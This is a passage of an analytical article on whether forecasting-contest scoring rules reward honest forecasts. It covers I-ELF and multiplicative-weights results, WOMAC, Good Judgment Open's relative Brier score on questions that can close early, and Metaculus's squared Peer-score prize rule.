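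That result still allows small distortions. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) removed them in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, using a version of I-ELF. For each past question, their algorithm draws one expert at random and gives that expert a bad mark with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, depending on how poor the forecast was. It then relies on the expert with the fewest bad marks. It redraws all the marks each round, so that no expert falls too far behind to catch up.

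Each question tests only one expert, so the algorithm learns slowly. Its regret grows as √(Tn) log T, compared with √(T log n) when the experts are known to be honest. Komiyama and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that any rule that keeps experts exactly honest must have regret of about this size when experts plan ahead. In their version where the organiser sees only the forecast of the expert picked in each round, regret grows faster, roughly as T^(2/3).

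### Fixed beliefs and related questions

The 2021 results assume that a forecaster would not change her beliefs if she saw her rivals' reports. The 4η limit probably holds without this assumption if the questions are independent, because her rivals' scores on each question stay between 0 and 1 however much they know. But Frongillo and colleagues do not prove this. Komiyama and colleagues allow for rivals who know something she doesn't, as Witkowski and colleagues did for I-ELF.

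The 2021 paper also assumes that the questions are independent and that forecasters believe they are. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this assumption fails. Every event has the same probability, either 25% or 75%, and nobody knows which. The correct forecast for each event is 50%, but over many questions it will almost always score worse than either a rival who always reports 25% or one who always reports 75%. Adding questions doesn't fix this, because they all depend on the same unknown probability.

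They relax the assumption by letting each question depend strongly on a small group of others. The group, including the question itself, can have at most b members. Learning the outcome of everything outside the group must change the question's probability by less than c. Under multiplicative weights, reports then stay within 4bη + c of beliefs, and

400b² ln(8n/δ)/ε²

questions are enough, provided that c is no more than ε/20. With 100 forecasters, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 9.7 million questions if b is 5. It is a steep price. If the questions came in separate groups of five identical copies, one would expect to need five times as many as with independent questions, but the theorem requires 25 times as many.

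The limit on c is also strict. In Frongillo and colleagues' example of American local elections, the races in one state form a group, and c covers the national mood. With a margin of 0.1, learning every result in the other 49 states could move a race's probability by no more than half a percentage point. A national swing can easily move it more. The 2023 paper still assumes fixed beliefs.

### Scoring people against the best of the crowd

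Both I-ELF and multiplicative weights add randomness to the choice of winner. WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), designed by Srinivasan and colleagues, instead tries to remove luck from the scoring. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%, one forecaster reports 6%, another reports 30%, and the event happens. The squared gaps between the forecasts and the outcome are 0.88 and 0.49, so the worse forecaster gains a large lead. If we instead measure against the average report of the most accurate of the other forecasters, and that average is 4%, the squared gaps are 0.0004 and 0.0676.

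WOMAC computes a separate reference forecast for each person on each question. To score Alice on question 7, it finds the combination of the other forecasters' reports that would have best predicted the outcomes of the other questions. It then applies that combination to their reports on question 7 to get the reference forecast, and Alice's score is the squared difference between her report and that forecast. The person with the lowest total wins. Contests usually have more people than questions, which makes it hard to fit a weight for everyone, so Srinivasan and colleagues prefer to average the reports of the most accurate few percent of the other forecasters.

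Their proof that honesty is an equilibrium when people are scored against the true probabilities relies on symmetry. When a forecaster chooses between two reports, one closer to her own estimate than the other, each possible truth that favours the further report has a mirror image that favours the closer one by the same amount. If her uncertainty falls away evenly on both sides of her estimate, she thinks the mirror image is more likely, so the closer report gives her a better chance of winning. The proof also requires her rivals' errors to be symmetrical. Symmetry makes more sense for the logarithm of the odds than for probabilities, which stop at 0 and 1.

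A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, the best forecaster is more likely to win when the reference is less noisy. This is the reason to replace outcomes with an average of good forecasts when the truth is unknown.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of past forecasts. One came from 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in the 2023 contest run by Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The other came from 304 users and 58 questions in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. The researchers repeatedly scored everyone on between 5 and 40 randomly chosen questions and checked how well those scores predicted ordinary squared-error scores on 10 other questions. WOMAC scores predicted them better in both datasets, though the gain was smaller in the second. The exact share of top forecasters in the average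 made little difference.

This is good evidence that WOMAC finds skill with fewer questions when people forecast as they did in those contests. It doesn't show how they would forecast if they knew that WOMAC would decide the winner. Srinivasan and colleagues have no proof that honesty would then be best, but they argue that forecasters needn't worry about guessing what others will say, because the method selects the others for being right. But suppose Alice has information that nobody else has, believes the probability is 0.8, and expects the best of the others to average 0.6. Reporting 0.6 would maximise her expected WOMAC score, so the organiser would lose the information that only she could provide.

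WOMAC is deterministic, and Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule can make honesty strictly best. Their counting argument applies to WOMAC because, once the rivals' reports are fixed, the outcomes can produce only finitely many sets of reference forecasts. WOMAC could at most make honesty best on average, for a forecaster who is unsure what her rivals will report and expects them to be honest.

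## Do the rewards on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus favour honest forecasts?

Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both reward some dishonest forecasts, even though neither simply gives one prize to the highest scorer. Good Judgment Open offers its best forecasters a chance to turn professional, but its score can favour exaggeration when a question might end early. Metaculus divides cash among many people and uses a proper score, but it squares people's totals to set the prizes. Squaring has a large effect on the incentives of people whose totals are near zero and little effect on those of people with large totals.

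### Recruitment through Good Judgment Open

According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, Good Judgment Open has more than 100,000 users, and its top performers can qualify as professional Superforecasters. The company recruits every autumn. It asks candidates to forecast on at least 100 questions, according to its recruitment page, as quoted in a comment on Bayesian's question *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?* Recruiters look most closely at candidates' average accuracy score per closed question, and they also consider the quality of their comments.

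The accuracy score compares her with the crowd. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula used by Cultivate Labs, which built the website's software. Its Brier score adds the squared gaps for both answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. For each day she had a forecast standing, the software subtracts the median of everyone's Brier scores that day from hers. It then averages these differences and multiplies the average by the share of the question's days that she covered. Lower scores are better. If she beats the median by 0.5 on both days of a two-day question, she gets −0.5. If she joins on the second day and beats the median by 0.5 that day, she gets −0.25.

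Because recruiters look at an average, a candidate can hurt her chances by answering a question even when she knows the answer. If the crowd says 5% and she knows the event won't happen, reporting 0% beats the crowd by only 0.005. Good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by an average of 0.05 or more, according to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021), so this answer would make a good forecaster's average worse. A Cultivate Labs developer, replying to an earlier post by Sempere and Lawsen, said that relative scores mostly avoid the problem because skipping a question counts the same as matching the median. That is true of a forecaster's total score, but not of the average that recruiters use.

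The website also has leaderboards for single questions and for "challenges", which are sets of questions on a topic. *Rank Estimation on GJ Open* cites the site's support staff as saying that it has no overall leaderboard. Short challenges give people a reason to gamble. Sempere and Lawsen simulated 10,000 tournaments with ten questions and 35 forecasters. Five skilled forecasters moved their report on the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than any other group. Ten equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even the unskilled ones.

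Gambling on one question should help much less with recruitment, which is based on at least 100 questions and not only on rank. But Sempere and Lawsen found a different problem that adding questions doesn't solve.

### Questions that can end early

They proved that the score is not proper when a question can end early. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question closes after a year. A forecaster who knows this will report 0% once the two weeks have passed without the event. What should she report during those two weeks?

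If the event happens, the software averages her score over two weeks, so her early report determines all of it. If the event doesn't happen, the same report covers only two of the 52 weeks. A high early report is therefore very valuable if she turns out to be right and costs little if she is wrong. Her expected penalty, measured as the squared gap, is

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52)r²,

which is lowest when r is 74%. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change this, because her report has almost no effect on the median.

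| Report for the first two weeks (belief 10%) | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty | Expected penalty if the average always covers 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.0004 | 0.081 | 0.0035 |
| 74% | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

The last column shows the remedy that Sempere and Lawsen propose. Always averaging over the full scheduled period makes each day count equally whether or not the event happens, so honest forecasting is again the best strategy. Metaculus already does this by giving everyone a score of zero for the time between an early ending and the scheduled close. Users are sometimes surprised to get a small score for being right, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why this happens.

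The distortion can be larger still. Under Sempere and Lawsen's formula, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance should report 88% if a two-year question can end early only on its first day. They give 99.86%, which seems to be a slip, but they are right that the best report approaches 100% as the early period gets shorter. They point out that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, could have had this flaw just when accurate probabilities mattered most.

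At least one forecaster noticed the incentive. On Foretell, another website built by Cultivate Labs, a user in the top 1% commented on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies: "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points." The user added that a negative answer would probably take five years, and by then the score wouldn't matter. Sempere and Lawsen also give an example from Good Judgment Open, where the crowd's early forecasts that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 looked too high. They don't think people inflated their forecasts deliberately, and the crowd may have expected him to leave.

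The flaw may also have contributed to the Good Judgment Project's earlier success. The project pushed its crowd averages toward 0% or 100%, and a score with this flaw can reward that even when the averages are already accurate. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the time a question is open and can't happen afterwards, the early forecast with the best expected score is 75%. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small. In their examples the flaw is worth 10% to 20% of the score, while Good Judgment reported that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

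Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the matter with IARPA during the original tournament, but other participants voted against a correction. The company uses a proper score on its private platform for professional Superforecasters, but it has been using a flawed score to choose them.

It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has corrected its rule since 2021. Foretell's successor still used the relative Brier score in September 2024, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention no adjustment for questions that end early. The initiative's website has since closed.

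### Why Metaculus squares its scores

The Peer score on Metaculus is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Forecasts must be between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps Peer scores between −691 and +691. A forecaster gets zero for any question she skips. Her rank in a tournament depends on the sum of her Peer scores, with lower weights for some closely related questions. Her share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, and she gets nothing if the sum is negative. In tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, Metaculus pays no prizes under $50 and gives that money to people with higher scores.

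In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain gives the example of a tournament with 30 questions and $1,000 in prizes. An excellent forecaster averages +40 per question and finishes with 1,200 points. Another is just as good but joins halfway through and finishes with 600. A third averages +10 and finishes with 300. These three win $762, $190 and $48, while two others finish below zero and win nothing. Under the newer $50 minimum prize, the third forecaster would also get nothing.

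Metaculus adopted this rule in March 2024. Before that, prizes were proportional to the exponential of a forecaster's total relative log score, multiplied by the share of the time she had active forecasts. In some tournaments one person won more than 90% of the money, which discouraged people who fell behind early. Metaculus tested possible replacements on past tournaments, and Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* reports the average results.

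| Rule | Share won by the top forecaster | Share won by the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Old exponential rule | 41% | 61% |
| Square of total Peer score | 21% | 73% |
| Square of total Baseline score (which compares people with chance) | 12% | 59% |

Metaculus also considered paying in proportion to total scores, but everyone would have got a very small share, and it wanted to reward the best forecasters more. Milder versions of the exponential rule either spread the money too thinly or reduced latecomers' prizes too much. Under one version, a good forecaster who joined a tenth of the way through would have kept only 42% of her prize, compared with 81% under squaring. Peer scores also have the advantage that adding very easy questions doesn't change the prizes, because everyone gets zero on a question where they all agree.

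Metaculus made the change mainly for simplicity and a fairer spread of money, but it also removed a strong reason to exaggerate. The old rule had the same exponential form as multiplicative weights, with a much steeper curve than the theory recommends. Suppose a forecaster believes 80% and everyone else reports 70%. Using natural logarithms, a report of r multiplied her claim on the prize money by r/0.7 if the event happened and by (1 − r)/0.3 if it didn't. By her own belief, the average multiplier was

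0.8r/0.7 + 0.2(1 − r)/0.3,

which rises in a straight line with r. If her share of the pool was small, she did best to report as close to 100% as the website allowed. This raised her expected prize by about 9% however many points she had.

### When squaring rewards exaggeration

A Peer score has the same form as the odds in ELF, which also depend on a forecaster's score minus the average of the others' scores. Honesty is best in ELF because her chance of winning rises linearly with that difference. Squaring the total makes the reward nonlinear, so an extra point is worth more to a forecaster with a high total. She therefore cares more about points she will get in the cases where she is already doing well.

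Metaculus says its rule is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. To test this, take the same forecaster, who believes 80% while everyone else reports 70%. If she has T points from other questions, her expected claim on the prize money is proportional to

0.8[T + 100 ln(r/0.7)]² + 0.2[T + 100 ln((1 − r)/0.3)]²,

with any negative total counted as zero. The table holds T and everyone else's claims fixed, and assumes that her share of the pool is small.

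| Points from other questions | Best report (belief 80%) | Increase in expected prize over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| +1,000 | 81.0% | 0.005% |
| +600 | 81.7% | 0.03% |
| +300 | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| +200 | 99.9% | 7% |
| +100 | 99.9% | 34% |

With 600 points, she gains so little that hardly anyone would bother. With 100 points, any report above 89% would take her total below zero if the event didn't happen. Once she is willing to risk that, she may as well report 99.9%, because totals of −1 and −470 both pay nothing. The $50 minimum makes this worse, since a small positive total may also pay nothing.

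A good forecaster who averages +20 needs 30 questions to reach 600 points. Many people never reach that total. The median Peer score on questions with a fixed set of answers was +2 as of November 2023, and someone who scored +2 on each of 50 questions would have only 100 points.

On Metaculus, the incentive to misreport is weaker at the start of a long tournament, when nobody knows their total. Suppose the forecaster expects to score about zero points on the other questions, with a standard deviation of 300. She could still do well on those, so a large loss on this question might cost her prize money. Her best report is then about 86%, and it raises her expected prize by only 0.35%. The incentive gets stronger as results come in. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months and opens new questions every Monday, according to its announcement. By the last month, an entrant can see roughly where she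 stands and decide whether to gamble.

The questions also need to be independent. If five questions were copies of the one in the example and each had full weight, even someone with 600 points would do best to report 99.9% on all of them, which would raise her expected prize by 25%. Lower weights for related questions therefore matter for honesty as well as fairness. If each copy had a weight of one fifth, the five together would count as a single question.

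A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Her own total is part of the sum that Metaculus divides by, so once she has a quarter of the pool, each extra point adds less to her share than the one before, if everyone else's totals stay fixed. In Sylvain's example, the leader has 76% of the pool. If she believed the probability on one more question was 80% and the others all reported 70%, her best report would be about 78.7%. This is a mild form of the hedging that Monroe and colleagues found in contests with one prize.

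### Medals and secrets

Besides prize money, Metaculus gives medals to the top performers in each tournament, and forecasters can cite a high rank when applying for work. A forecaster who cares more about finishing first than about winning slightly more money is in effect competing in a contest where the highest score wins, however the prize money is divided.

Sempere and Lawsen estimated how much exaggeration could help such a person by simulating tournaments of five numerical questions, scored by the rule Metaculus used at the time. A perfect forecaster competing against 30 others finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she was honest, and 17.3% of the time when she changed the spread of her forecasts on two of the questions. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

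Sempere and Lawsen also doubt that awarding the prize money by lottery would be enough, because the reputation from a high rank may be worth more than the prize. Forecasters can enter many contests and publicise only their best results, so a bad result does little harm to their reputation. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but forecasters would then lose a reward that many value, and organisers might have to offer more money.

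Relative scores also discourage people from sharing what they know. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% expects to gain about 2.6 Peer points by reporting 80% while everyone else reports 70%. If she posts her evidence and persuades them all, she expects to gain nothing. ELF has the same problem because it also subtracts rivals' scores. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or less of the questions they forecast. One of the ten told them that tournaments with cash prizes were a particular reason to comment less.

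Both websites partly make up for this by rewarding comments separately. Good Judgment considers comments when it recruits, and the Metaculus Cup sets aside part of its $5,000 for the ten best, including well-argued ones that point in the wrong direction. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open can also see each other's probabilities. The Cultivate Labs developer noted that this makes it hard to mislead people with a comment, because anyone can check it against its author's forecast.

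Someone with several accounts could exploit the Metaculus rule in two ways. Two accounts with identical forecasts would each earn a share, nearly doubling a small prize. Accounts that deliberately forecast badly would lower the average that the main account has to beat. Metaculus's competition rules, last changed in June 2025, disqualify anyone who enters more than once.

### Why organisers avoid the lotteries

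As with I-ELF, Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used multiplicative weights, and they attribute this partly to organisers' dislike of picking winners at random. The Cultivate Labs developer said the company had tried "probabilistic rewards", possibly simpler lotteries, and found them somewhat helpful, but gave no details.

Dislike of random winners can't fully explain the choice Metaculus made, because it divides its prize money and so doesn't need to draw a winner. It could pay each of n entrants this share of the pool:

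(1/n) × (1 + average Peer score/691).

This is ELF with shares of the prize in place of odds of winning it. The shares add up to 1 and can't be negative, and honest forecasting maximises an entrant's expected payment. But with a $5,000 prize and 100 entrants, someone who averaged zero would get $50 and a good forecaster who averaged +20 would get $51.45, so nearly all the money would go to people for taking part.

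Sempere and Lawsen saw the same difficulty with rewarding forecasters with lottery tickets. If better forecasts earn only a few more tickets, people have little reason to do more than copy the crowd, but if they earn many more, people again have an incentive to exaggerate their forecasts.
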